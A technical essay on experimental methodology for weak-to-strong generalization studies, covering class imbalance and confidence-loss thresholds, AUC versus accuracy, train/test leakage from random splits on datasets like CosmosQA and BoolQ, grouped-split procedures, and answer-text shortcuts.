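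The requirement made little difference for most of the models and datasets Burns and colleagues tried, but helped significantly in a few settings.

### When half is the wrong share

Suppose only a quarter of the items are positive, and the student ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The threshold still puts half of the batch on the positive side, so a third of the wrong answers get a hard label of 1. For example, the supervisor might give a wrong answer a probability of 0.1 and the student 0.2, with the threshold at 0.15. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixed label is 0.55, so training raises the student's probability for the answer even though both models had put it well below 0.5.

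More generally, if the true share of positives is $\pi$ and the batches are large, a student that ranks the items perfectly gets the wrong hard label on a fraction $|\pi - 0.5|$ of them, which is 25% in this example.

Small batches cause a milder version of the problem even when the dataset is exactly balanced, because a random batch rarely contains equal numbers of each class. A student that ranked every item perfectly would still get the wrong hard label on about 7% of items with batches of 32 and 14% with batches of 8. These errors fall on the items nearest the threshold. They go in both directions, so they partly cancel over many batches, unlike errors from an unbalanced dataset, which mostly go in one direction.

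Mallen and Belrose trained with the confidence loss in batches of 8, the most their hardware's memory allowed, and they warn that batch size is important. When a weak label cost one tenth as much as a true label, the confidence loss never beat plain training in their comparison. The two were within a point at the four budgets that would buy between 17 and 1,025 true labels. The small batches may have contributed, but Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for students of modest size.

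For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of positives from the supervisor's predictions. Their released code does this by default. It averages the weak labels in each batch and sets the threshold so that the same share of the student's predictions counts as positive.

This works if the supervisor's average is about right, which is plausible when it trained on data with the same class shares. It works less well if the supervisor trained on balanced data and then labels an unbalanced strong half. A supervisor that gets 69% of each class right would call 40% of the items positive when only 25% are.

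The released code also differs from the paper in how it weights the confidence term. The paper describes a gradual increase to the full value, but in the code the weight rises to only 0.05 during the first tenth of training and then jumps to 0.5. Studies that use the code are therefore testing a slightly different method, which may affect their results.

### Evidence from experiments

There is little direct evidence on imbalance. Burns and colleagues mention negative results with confidence losses when the training data was highly imbalanced or when they left out their rebalancing procedure. They give no figures, and they make the remark while discussing two simpler losses that push the student's probabilities away from 0.5. The remark is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much imbalance is harmful.

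BoolQ looks like a natural test because about 62% of its answers are yes and the released code doesn't rebalance them. Lang and colleagues built on that code and tried several losses with the same student, Qwen-14B. One was the product loss, which needs no threshold. It multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each class, rescales the products to sum to 1 and uses the result as the training label.

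| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy on BoolQ | Student, plain training | Student, confidence loss | Student, product loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Lang and colleagues don't report whether the test set kept BoolQ's original proportions. If it did, then with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the confidence loss lowered the student's score to roughly what it would get by always answering yes. GPT-2 itself would have scored only about 3 points better than that, and its labels would have contained little information about individual questions.

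The quality of the weak labels seems to have mattered more to the drop than class imbalance or a badly placed threshold. Imbalance alone cannot explain the drop, because both losses helped on the same dataset when the supervisor was better. A badly placed threshold isn't a good explanation either, since the product loss has no threshold and did slightly worse. Still, balancing BoolQ first would let an experimenter see immediately whether a score of 62% was better than always giving the same answer.

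EleutherAI had to adapt the threshold because it processed one item at a time. It used the median of the student's latest 32 predictions, which again treats about half of the items as positive. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit from the confidence loss was weak. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, and a fair coin would give 16 or more heads in 21 flips only 1.3% of the time. But tests that take the size of the differences into account gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that it lost by relatively large margins on the other five datasets. The experiment compared loss functions, not class shares, so it provides little evidence about how the median threshold behaves on unbalanced data.

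### Accuracy and ROC AUC

EleutherAI measured performance with ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of items in each class. The ROC curve plots the share of positive items a model accepts against the share of negative items it accepts, as its cutoff moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the area under this curve, which equals the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one (ties count as half).

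A model that gives every item the same score has an AUC of 0.5, regardless of class balance. The model with $d = 1$ has an AUC of 0.76 both on balanced data and on data with three negatives per positive, but its best possible accuracy rises from 69% to 78%. If the test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives for each question, any scoring rule that sees only the question has an AUC of exactly 0.5, so the earlier guarantee also holds for AUC.

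AUC's drawback is that it ignores the cutoff between yes and no. Suppose a student gives every correct answer a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 and every wrong answer one between 0.55 and 0.65. Its AUC is 1, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it labels every answer correct and gets only half of a balanced test set right. *Balancing the Scales* similarly warns that AUC can obscure a classifier's ordinary error rate, especially when the classes are extremely imbalanced.

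If the confidence loss uses a threshold based on the wrong class share, it can shift all of a student's probabilities in one direction without changing their order much. Accuracy would then fall but AUC would barely change, so reporting both makes the problem visible. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, is another good option for an unbalanced test set. A constant answer scores 50% on it, and a bad cutoff still lowers the score.

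### Balanced pools and unbalanced samples

A balanced dataset can still produce unbalanced training sets. Mallen and Belrose balanced the pool from which they drew training and validation items, but didn't require each sample to be balanced. Their test sets were balanced.

The difference is negligible for thousands of items, but the study also covered very small labeling budgets. In a random sample of 16 items, the share of positives has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and about one such sample in thirteen has at least 12 items of the same class. A classifier trained on a sample that skewed could easily learn to favor the larger class.

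Mallen and Belrose used AUC on the validation set to decide when to stop training, which avoids rewarding a model for favoring the larger class. But AUC is undefined when all the items in a sample belong to one class, as happens in one out of eight random samples of four items from a balanced dataset.

One reason to leave the samples unbalanced is that someone who pays for 16 labels cannot choose eight items of each class beforehand without already knowing the labels. Similarly, the experimenter balances the strong half of a weak-to-strong experiment using true labels, which a real supervisor of a more capable system would not have.

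The confidence loss relies on half of the items being positive, a fact that the weak supervisor didn't provide. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold builds in a prior over the labels. The advantage is small, since the prior is one number for the whole dataset. Someone without that number could estimate it with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points by carefully checking 100 random items.

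### Tasks where one class is rare

Real oversight tasks are seldom balanced. Mallen and Belrose give the example of deciding whether AI-written code has security vulnerabilities. Suppose 10 programs out of 1,000 are vulnerable, and a model catches 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would score 90% on a balanced test, but among these 1,000 programs it would flag 9 vulnerable ones and 99 safe ones, so only about 8% of the programs it flagged would be vulnerable. A high score on balanced items can therefore overstate how useful the model would be.

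Despite this objection, there is a good case for balancing the test set. Plain accuracy would be even less informative on the original mix, where calling every program safe scores 99%. A balanced test measures how well the model separates the two classes, and if the experimenter reports accuracy on each class, readers can calculate the false alarm rate for any share of vulnerable programs they expect. A balanced test also measures the detection rate more precisely. A natural sample of 1,000 programs contains only 10 vulnerable ones, so a detection rate of 90% would have a standard error of 9.5 points. With 500 vulnerable programs, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

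The reply is much less convincing for training. If the same model were the weak supervisor and labeled a balanced strong half, 90% of its positive labels would be correct. On the natural mix, only 8% of its positive labels would be correct, while nearly all of its negative labels would be. The student would learn from a very different pattern of errors, and no formula converts its PGR in one case into its PGR in the other. To study rare events, an experimenter would have to train the student on a strong half with the natural class shares, but could still use a balanced test set to compare the student with the supervisor and the ceiling.

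## Splitting the data when items share a question or passage

The supervisor's labels for the strong half should reflect its ability on unfamiliar questions. If items about the same question appear in both halves, the supervisor has already trained on a true label for that question, which may help or mislead it when it labels the item in the strong half. This is a form of leakage, in which information about an item's true label reaches a model through a related item in another part of the data.

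Burns and colleagues describe a split in their paper that prevents this by keeping related items together. However, both training scripts in their released code assign rows to the halves at random, even when rows share a question or passage. This makes no difference on some datasets but separates a large share of the related items on others.

### How often a random split separates siblings

Call an item exposed if at least one of its siblings is in the other half. In a group of $g$ siblings, each item has $g-1$ others, and each of those has about an even chance of landing in the same half as it. The chance that all of them do is $2^{-(g-1)}$, so

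$$P(\text{exposed}) \approx 1 - 2^{-(g-1)}$$

The formula is approximate only because the halves have fixed sizes, which hardly matters with thousands of items.

| Group | $g$ | Chance that an item is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One item per question, no shared passages | 1 | 0 |
| One correct and one wrong answer per question | 2 | 1/2 |
| All four answer options | 4 | 7/8 |
| Two questions about one passage, two items each | 4 | 7/8 |
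| Ten items about one passage | 10 | 99.8% |

The released code makes one item per SciQ question and leaves out the supporting paragraph, so a random split does no harm unless the dataset contains duplicate questions. If someone switched to the all-pairs method but kept the random split, half of the items would be exposed.

CosmosQA items include a passage, and the passages repeat often. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmos QA*, describe asking crowd workers for up to two questions about each paragraph, and they report 25,588 training questions on 13,715 paragraphs. These totals are enough to calculate a minimum exposure. A group of $g$ items contains $g - g/2^{g-1}$ exposed items on average. Since $g$ is never larger than $2^{g-1}$, that is at least $g-1$. Adding this up over $m$ passages and $n$ items gives

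$$\text{share exposed} \ge 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

For CosmosQA, the share exposed is at least 46%, and exactly 46% if no paragraph has more than two rows. Some paragraphs may have more, because a question with two correct answers takes up two rows. If a single worker wrote all the questions for each paragraph, no paragraph has more than four rows, and the share exposed is at most 54%.

The newer training script uses only the first 20,000 rows by default. Those rows cover at most 13,715 paragraphs, so a random split still exposes at least 31% of them. Exposure would be much higher with the all-pairs method and the full training set, at about 85% if every paragraph had one or two rows.

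It is less clear how often passages repeat in BoolQ. TensorFlow's dataset catalog lists 9,427 training and 3,270 validation questions but no count of distinct passages. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used questions that people had asked of their own accord, so two people may have asked about the same thing. The user sbordt published a deduplicated subset of the validation questions for a study of data contamination, which suggests some repetition, but the dataset card does not give the number removed. Anyone with the dataset can count the distinct passages and apply the formula. If there were 8,000 in the training set, for example, a random split would expose at least 15% of the items.

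### Remembering the answer or only the label

Leakage between the halves can make the weak labels better or worse, depending on what the supervisor remembers.

Suppose the weak half contains the SciQ question about the least dangerous kind of radioactive decay paired with "alpha decay", labeled 1, and the strong half contains the same question paired with "beta decay". A supervisor that has learned the correct answer will correctly reject beta decay, but one that has learned only that this question goes with label 1 will wrongly accept it.

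The supervisor gains less if it trains on the wrong item and is tested on the correct one. Learning that beta decay is wrong tells it little about alpha decay, which could also have been wrong. But if it repeats the label it remembers, it will still make an error, this time by rejecting the correct answer. When each question has one correct and one wrong item, repeating one item's label for the other is always a mistake.

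For other kinds of siblings, the label is sometimes a better guide:

| Siblings | How often repeating the sibling's label is right |
|---|---|
| One correct and one wrong answer to the same question | 0% |
| Two of the four options for the same question | 50% |
| Two CosmosQA questions about one passage, labels set by coin flip | 50% |
| Two unrelated BoolQ questions about one passage | about 53% |
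| Exact copies of one item | 100% |

The BoolQ figure assumes that the two answers are independent and that 62% of answers are yes, the share that Clark and colleagues report. Paraphrased questions should almost always have the same answer, so the label of one is a very good guide to the label of the other.

A random split also undoes the all-pairs method's protection against memorizing one label per question. When the split separates a pair, the supervisor trains on the question with only one label. This happens to half of the items in the weak half, and the supervisor can fit all of those by memorizing each question's label.

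Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Assume that the supervisor gets 70% of unfamiliar items right, whether the candidate answer is correct or wrong. After a random split of pairs, half of the strong half is exposed. In half of those cases, a quarter of the strong half, the item shows a wrong answer and the supervisor has trained on the correct one. If it recalls the correct answer for a fraction $a$ of this quarter, and repeats the sibling's label on a fraction $b$ of all exposed items, its accuracy on the strong half is approximately

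$$0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30\,a - 0.50 \times 0.70\,b = 0.70 + 0.075\,a - 0.35\,b$$

This assumes that the two kinds of memory affect different items. The supervisor would gain only 7.5 points of accuracy from recalling every answer it could use, but would lose 5 points from repeating the label on one in seven exposed items. The two effects cancel when $a$ is nearly five times $b$, so for simple pairs leakage could easily make the weak labels worse.

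Shared passages are different because the supervisor can learn facts from one question that help it answer another. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the narrator needs someone to dress them every morning, and the correct explanation is a physical disability. A supervisor that had learned this would have an advantage on a second question asking why the narrator found daily life humbling. Knowledge about a passage probably helps across questions in CosmosQA, since the exact question matters little. When Huang and colleagues removed the question from the input of a fine-tuned BERT model, its accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 64.5%. Much of the task seems to be judging whether an answer fits the passage.

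CosmosQA can also produce exact copies. When a question has two correct answers, its two rows start out with the same three wrong answers. If the rows still share those answers in the final dataset, the one-draw method has a 1/12 chance of turning them into identical items, because both coin flips must select a wrong answer and both draws must select the same one. The supervisor could then label an item it had already trained on.

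Memorized labels tend to be confident, so they have a disproportionate influence on the student. A soft label of 0.98 pulls the student much further from its own prediction than a label of 0.6 does. Filters that keep only confident labels would make this worse. Burns and colleagues tried training on the 5% to 20% of items in each class where the supervisor was most confident. After a random split, this filter would favor items whose siblings the supervisor had memorized, including items it had labeled wrongly.

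### The effect on PGR

The PGR formula uses the supervisor's test accuracy as its starting point, which makes sense if the labels the student trained on are about as accurate as the supervisor's answers on the test set. Leakage between the halves undermines this assumption because it changes the supervisor's accuracy on the strong half but not on the test set.

In the following invented example, the supervisor scores 70% on the test set and the ceiling 90%, but the accuracy of the weak labels varies:

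| Split | Accuracy of weak labels | Student's test accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 70% | 78% | 40% |
| Random, helpful leakage | 80% | 84% | 70% |
| Random, misleading leakage | 65% | 75% | 25% |

The student in the second row has a much higher PGR than the student in the first row because it had better labels, not because it generalizes better beyond its supervisor. If we replace the supervisor's test accuracy in the formula with the accuracy of the weak labels, the second row gives $(84-80)/(90-80)$, or 40%. The other two rows also give 40%. All three students close the same share of the gap between their labels' accuracy and the ceiling, so the differences in PGR come entirely from the split.

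Under the earlier assumptions, simple pairs could not raise label accuracy by ten points. A rise that large would be possible if a third of the strong half were copies of items from the weak half and the supervisor had memorized them all.

Leakage could also affect how researchers explain a student's success. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. It proposes that the two models have learned different things, and tests this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. The hypothesis is sensible, but leakage would be a simpler explanation if it had raised the accuracy of the teacher's labels to 80%, because the student would then be less accurate than the labels it trained on. There is no sign that this happened in the study. Reporting the accuracy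 of the teacher's labels next to the teacher's test accuracy would let readers rule it out.

The validation set should also share no questions or passages with the student's training set, because the student's agreement with the weak labels on validation items usually determines when training stops. If the sets overlap, the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes about a particular passage and repeat them on the validation items. Agreement would then keep rising while true accuracy fell, and training would stop too late.

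### When the pool includes the supervisor's own training items

In their study of labeling budgets, Mallen and Belrose deliberately let the student's data overlap with the weak model's training data. They trained the weak model on 8,000 items with true labels for three epochs (complete passes through the data). They then collected its predictions on those items and on up to 50,500 new ones, and drew the student's training and validation items from the combined pool.

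Any memory of those 8,000 items makes the supervisor's labels more accurate. The size of the gain depends on how much the supervisor memorized and on the items' share of the pool, which is 14% in a full pool of 58,500. If the supervisor were right on 95% of its own training items and 70% of new ones, the full pool's labels would be 73.4% accurate. The share would be larger for datasets too small to fill the pool. If CosmosQA supplied one item for each of its 25,588 training questions, the supervisor's training items would make up 31% of the pool, and with the same accuracies the labels would be 77.8% accurate.

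This probably does little harm to the study's main conclusions, because the reason the cheap labels are accurate matters little when deciding how to spend a labeling budget. Mallen and Belrose measured the weak labels' accuracy on the training data and warn that it may differ from accuracy on the test task. They also compared methods by test accuracy and cost, not PGR. Still, the mixture is unusual because some labels are nearly perfect and the rest are much worse. A different mixture with the same average accuracy might change the point at which true labels become the better purchase.

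Anyone who reuses the design to measure PGR should leave out the supervisor's training items. This removes only 14% of the data with a full pool, but a much larger share of a small dataset, where it may be better to train the supervisor on fewer items.

Mallen and Belrose also trained the student in two stages, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of items with true labels. They don't mention grouping items by question or passage when describing the data, so an item in the second stage could share a question or passage with one in the first. This is less worrying than leakage into the supervisor's labels, because the true labels in the second stage are part of the budget and the student is supposed to learn from them. The test set must not share questions or passages with either stage.

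### Overlap with the test set

A benchmark's official training and test sets may also share passages. For CosmosQA and BoolQ, the code Burns and colleagues released trains on the official training set and tests on the official validation set.

The evidence on CosmosQA is indirect but fairly reassuring. Huang and colleagues took the validation and test questions at random from those written by their best workers. If they sampled individual questions, they could easily have separated two questions about the same paragraph. Two features of their counts suggest that they kept paragraphs whole:

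- The training, validation and test sets contain 13,715, 2,460 and 5,711 paragraphs. These add up to 21,886, which is the number of distinct contexts given in the paper's introduction. If some paragraphs appeared in two sets, the sum would be larger than the number of distinct paragraphs. (The total in the paper's table is 21,866, presumably a typing error.)
- The test set has 1.23 questions per paragraph and the validation set 1.22. If Huang and colleagues had sampled individual questions, the test set, which is more than twice as large, should have contained noticeably more questions per paragraph.

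Neither point is proof. For example, the total of 21,886 could be a sum of the three counts. Comparing the passages directly would settle the matter.

In an ordinary benchmark, overlap between training and test data makes models look better than they are. In a weak-to-strong experiment, it can lower PGR because the three models train on different labels. Suppose 10% of the test items are exact copies of training items, these copies are of average difficulty, and every model memorizes its training labels. The ceiling model trains on the strong half, as in the older of the two released scripts.

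| Where the copies are | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 70% | 78% | 90% | 40% |
| Weak half | 73% | 78% | 90% | 29% |
| Strong half | 70% | 77.2% | 91% | 34% |

Copies in the weak half raise only the supervisor's accuracy, because the supervisor has memorized their true labels. Copies in the strong half raise the ceiling but slightly lower the student's accuracy, because the student has memorized the supervisor's labels, 30% of which are wrong. The newer script trains the ceiling on the weak half, so copies there would raise both the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, and PGR would be 28%. Full memorization is an extreme assumption, but weaker memorization would move PGR in the same direction.

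A dataset with many duplicates might have both leakage between the halves that raises PGR and overlap with the test set that lowers it. These effects can partly cancel, so a plausible PGR is no evidence that the split was clean.

Splitting cannot remove test questions that the models have already seen in pretraining. Grouping questions and passages also doesn't address the broader problem that Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage", which is that pretraining data contains a great deal of human-level work on similar tasks. This may make a model's abilities easier to draw out than those of a system that surpassed the people who wrote its training data.

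### Measurements from other kinds of data

No published weak-to-strong study appears to have measured leakage between the weak and strong halves. Recent studies of other data give some idea of how large the effects of leakage can be, but they all measure overlap between training and test sets.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran controlled experiments on 2,047 two-class tabular datasets. In one, Roth copied evaluation rows into the training data and measured how much each model's AUC rose. With 10% duplication, AUC rose by about 0.01 to 0.03 on average for the more flexible models. Models that can memorize individual rows gained most. A decision tree, which can fit every training row exactly, gained 0.011 more than logistic regression, which cannot, at 5% duplication and 0.064 more at 30%.

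Roth also compared random and grouped splits, but on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks. Keeping all the rows about an advertisement together lowered the AUC by about 0.01. Roth points out that most public datasets have lost the columns that identify such groups, so the experiment was hard to repeat elsewhere. Roth also says it is an open question whether the findings apply to text.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Refnd*. They predicted the antibacterial potency of 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids), many of which are close variants of one another. They trained a linear model and a small neural network on the same features, varied only the split, and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true potency on the test set.

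| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Grouped with standard clustering software | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grouped with Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

Harder test sets could explain part of the drop, but a second comparison suggests leakage. Within one random split, the neural network's correlation was 0.729 on test peptides with a very similar peptide in the training set and 0.498 on those without one. The lower correlation is close to the result with the strictest grouping.

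The neural network's advantage over the linear model also disappeared. This matters for PGR, which depends on the accuracy gap between a large model and a small one. If a large language model memorizes more than a small one during fine-tuning, overlap with the test set could create part of the gap that the student is supposed to close.

The numbers should not be applied to converted question-answering datasets. Similar peptides tend to have similar potency, and Roth's duplicate rows have the same label as the originals, so memorization nearly always helps in those datasets. When each question has one correct and one wrong answer, however, siblings always have opposite labels. Language models in weak-to-strong experiments also see each item only a few times. Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs, while Lavertu and colleagues trained the linear model for 100 epochs.

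Testing for leakage directly would take little compute. An experimenter could run the same experiment on CosmosQA, or on SciQ with two items per question, once with a random split and once with a grouped split of equal size. Comparing the accuracy of the weak labels in the two runs would show the leakage, and comparing PGR would show how much the leakage affected the result. Comparing the supervisor's accuracy on exposed and unexposed items in the same strong half would also give evidence of leakage, without training a student.

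### Making a grouped split

The easiest method is to split the questions before pairing them with answers, so that all items made from the same question end up in the same part of the data.

**1. Normalizing the text.** This step makes a copy of each question and passage with uniform capitalization, spacing and quotation marks. The copy is only for comparing texts, and the models receive the original wording. Keeping digits, decimal points and words such as "not" is safer, because removing them can make different questions look identical.

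The second step is to remove duplicates. If two rows have the same passage, question and answers, one should be deleted. If they have the same passage and question but different correct answers, as happens in CosmosQA, they should be merged into one question with two correct answers. If an answer is labeled correct in one row and wrong in the other, at least one label is probably a mistake, and someone should check the question or drop it.

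A common way to find near duplicates is to divide the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across both. "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" and "What is the most dangerous radioactive decay?" score 75% but have different answers. "Which radioactive decay poses the least danger?" asks the same thing as the first question but scores only 40% against it, so no threshold would handle both pairs correctly. It is therefore better to delete only near duplicates that a person or a reliable model has confirmed, and to link the other similar questions so that they stay in the same split. Linking two unrelated questions by mistake does little harm, whereas deleting one loses data.

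**3. Linking related questions.** Two questions are linked if they share a passage or are near duplicates. Questions that are linked, directly or through others, form one group. For example, if A and B share a passage and C is a near duplicate of B, all three belong together, even though A and C have nothing obvious in common. Lavertu and colleagues split their peptides on the same principle.

How to link items depends on the dataset. In SciQ without paragraphs, it is natural to link them by question text. In CosmosQA, many questions are variations on "What may happen next?", and their meaning depends on the passage. Linking these by wording alone could connect a large part of the dataset, so items should be linked by shared passage.

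**4. Very large groups have to be broken up.** If one group contains much of the dataset, assigning it whole makes the two halves unequal. Lavertu and colleagues divide such a group into clusters with many links inside them and few between them, then delete any training item that is still linked to a test item. A weak-to-strong experiment needs the same deletion between the weak and strong halves, and between the student's training and validation sets.

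**5. Each group goes into one part.** Each group, taken in random order, goes to whichever half currently has fewer questions, so the halves differ by at most the size of the largest group. The validation set should consist of whole groups from the strong half. If the benchmark has an official test set, it should stay as it is and every training group linked to it should be removed, which makes the results easier to compare with those of other studies.

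**6. Making and balancing the items.** The next step is to pair the questions with answers and balance the classes within each part. If the experiment needs fewer items, it is better to leave out whole groups than individual rows, partly because this keeps each question balanced. Saving a group number with every item lets other researchers repeat the split and calculate standard errors by group.

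A much smaller change to the released code removes most of the problem. Its CosmosQA and BoolQ items already contain the passage, so an experimenter can list the distinct passages, assign each one to a half at random, and put every item in the same half as its passage. This keeps exact repeats of a passage together, but it can still separate passages that differ by only a few words.

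## Answer length, wording and other clues in the answer text

Correct answers in a balanced dataset may still be longer on average, sound more natural or contain different words than incorrect ones. A model that picks up such a difference can predict many labels without knowing the subject. Balancing the classes limits what a model can learn from the question alone, and grouping related questions limits leakage between parts of the data, but neither step changes the text of the answers.

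*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical correlation that lets a model do well without acquiring all the knowledge the task is meant to require. In SciQ, the answer option "zeta decay" gives models one such shortcut because no such decay exists.

Balancing the yes/no labels within each question limits a rule that uses only the question to 50% accuracy. A rule that uses only the answer text can score higher, because in ordinary benchmarks some answer texts appear more often with one label than the other.

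### How much length can reveal

Length is the easiest clue to measure. Let $p(\ell)$ be the share of correct answers that have length $\ell$, and $r(\ell)$ the share of wrong answers that do. In balanced data, the best length-only rule predicts "correct" wherever $p(\ell)$ is larger than $r(\ell)$ and "wrong" wherever it is smaller. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \max\big(p(\ell), r(\ell)\big)$$

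The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference, and the shares in each class add up to 1. The accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_\ell \big|p(\ell) - r(\ell)\big|$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two length distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no length in common. Here is an invented example:

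| Length | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Difference | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 40% | 20 points | Wrong |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | Either |
| Long | 50% | 30% | 20 points | Correct |

The differences add up to 0.4, so TV is 0.2 and the rule is right 60% of the time.

Balancing makes answer length a more useful clue. With three wrong answers for every correct one, even the long answers would be wrong more often than correct, by nine to five. The best length-only rule would then ignore length and answer "wrong" every time, scoring 75%. In the balanced dataset, using length raises accuracy by 10 points over a constant answer.

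The formula holds for any feature of the answer, including its full text. The TV for the full text determines the highest accuracy any answer-only model could reach, and the TV for a single feature such as length gives a lower bound on that maximum. Combining weak clues can also improve accuracy. If three independent clues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 65% of the time.

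TV is easy to overestimate from a small sample. With 20 length categories and 500 answers in each class, samples from two identical distributions would typically differ enough by chance to give an apparent accuracy of 55% or 56%. Choosing the rule on one part of the data and scoring it on another is safer.

CosmosQA's correct and wrong answers differ only slightly in average length. Huang and colleagues report averages of 8.0 tokens for correct answers and 7.6 for wrong ones in the training set, and 9.7 and 9.1 in the validation set. These averages don't determine TV, which also depends on the shapes of the two length distributions. But if lengths in both classes were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 tokens, a length-only rule would score about 52% on the training set and 53% on the validation set.

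### What conversion hides

A converted item shows only one answer, so a model can't pick the longest option, but it can still learn that long answers are usually correct.

How much of the length clue survives conversion to yes/no depends on how much answer lengths vary between questions. Suppose the correct answer is always one word longer than each of its distractors, and the distractors range evenly from 1 to 10 words across questions. In the multiple-choice format, picking the longest option is always right. After conversion, answers of 2 to 10 words are equally common in both classes, so only answers of 1 or 11 words can be labelled from length alone. The total variation distance (TV) between the two length distributions is 0.1, and the best length-only rule scores 55%. If instead every distractor in the dataset had two words and every correct answer had three, length would still identify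 every correct answer after conversion.

A model that also reads the question can recover some of the length comparison by learning what counts as long for each kind of question. For example, questions that ask for a reason usually have longer answers than questions that ask for a name. An answer-only baseline misses this part of the length clue.

Teachers have long had rules against such giveaways in exams. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 of these rules. They flagged 52% of HellaSwag items for options of unequal length, although this doesn't reveal how often the correct ending was the longer one. Many of the clues they describe depend on comparing options, but others remain in a single converted item:

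| Clue | After conversion |
|---|---|
| The correct answer is the longest option | Hidden, unless it is also long by the dataset's standards |
| The correct answer is the odd one out | Hidden |
| The correct answer combines elements that recur in the distractors | Hidden |
| Wrong answers contain absolute words such as "never" | Visible |
| The correct answer repeats words from the question | Visible |
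| A wrong answer doesn't fit the question's grammar | Visible |

### Clues from how people and models wrote the answers

Correct and wrong answers often come from different sources. HellaSwag is the clearest case, because people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) points out that the correct endings may therefore have a recognizable style. Converting the dataset to yes/no questions doesn't remove a difference in style, and HellaSwag endings are long enough for it to be noticeable.

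SciQ is less clear-cut. The correct answers come from textbook paragraphs, and crowd workers had to keep them to three words or fewer. Workers could take at most two distractors from the suggestions of Welbl and colleagues' ranking model and had to write the rest themselves.

The ranking model used length, word frequency and word endings, so its suggestions should resemble the correct answer in those respects. This similarity and the three-word limit probably make length a weak clue in SciQ.

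Unnatural wording is a more likely clue. When the correct answer had several words, the model created extra candidates by replacing one of them. For "activation energy", its suggestions included "conversely energy", "membrane energy" and "context energy". A language model trained on a lot of scientific text can detect that these are not established terms. Welbl and colleagues say the suggestions needed filtering by workers, who could reject poor ones, but it is unclear how many survived.

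The TV formula gives an idea of how much made-up terms would matter. If a fifth of the distractors were recognizable as made-up terms and the rest looked just like correct answers, TV would be 0.2, and an answer-only model could reach 60% accuracy. This clue may also be easier for a large model to use than for a small one, because it depends on knowing which scientific terms exist.

Some answer texts recur across many questions, mostly with the same label. Suppose "electrons" is the candidate answer in ten SciQ items and is correct in eight of them. A model that always accepts it is right on 80% of those items. The supervisor can learn from the weak half that "electrons" is usually correct and apply that to new questions in the strong half. Keeping related questions in the same half doesn't prevent this, since the ten questions may have nothing else in common.

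To measure this clue, an experimenter has to count the labels in one part of the data and test the resulting rule on another, because if the same part were used for both, any answer that appears only once would predict its own label perfectly.

Attempts to make a dataset harder can also leave clues. The instructions for CosmosQA's question writers recommended using few words from the paragraph in correct answers and many in wrong ones, so that simple word matching would fail. If the writers had followed this advice closely, a model could have learned to reject answers that share many words with the paragraph. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this clue is weak. A method that picks the option most similar to some stretch of the paragraph scored 24.9% on the test set, where chance is 25%. It should have scored well below chance if correct answers had overlapped with the paragraph much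 less than wrong ones.

### "None of the above" in CosmosQA

Some CosmosQA questions include the option "None of the above choices". When the code that Burns and colleagues released converts these questions, every item containing that phrase gets the label 0, so the phrase is a perfectly reliable clue.

Huang and colleagues added the phrase to the dataset in two ways. Crowd workers had found 2,369 questions too easy because they could answer them without the paragraph or without using common sense. Huang and colleagues replaced the correct answer to each of these with the phrase, so that the phrase became correct. They also picked 70% of the other 33,219 questions at random and, in each, replaced the wrong answer that three BERT models together rated least plausible. The phrase is therefore a wrong option about ten times as often as it is the correct one.

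When the phrase is the correct answer, the code's special rule for CosmosQA always shows another option with label 0. For every other question, the usual coin flip can show the phrase only as a wrong answer, so the phrase never appears with label 1.

The developers presumably added the special rule because "None of the above choices" makes no sense as a correct answer when no other choices are shown. The code still uses it as a wrong answer, which makes just as little sense.

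Let $q$ be the share of questions for which the phrase is correct. Half of the remaining questions give positive items, so the share of positives is

$$\frac{1-q}{2}$$

Huang and colleagues report that $q$ is 5.9% in the training set and 8.7% in the validation set, which the code uses for testing. The share of items that show the phrase is about $(1-q) \times 0.7 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}$. Here $(1-q) \times 0.7$ is the share of questions that include the phrase as a wrong option, $\frac{1}{2}$ is for the coin flip, and $\frac{1}{3}$ is for the choice among three wrong options. The table assumes that the 70% figure holds in both sets.

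| | Training set | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase is the correct answer ($q$) | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Positive items | 47% | 46% |
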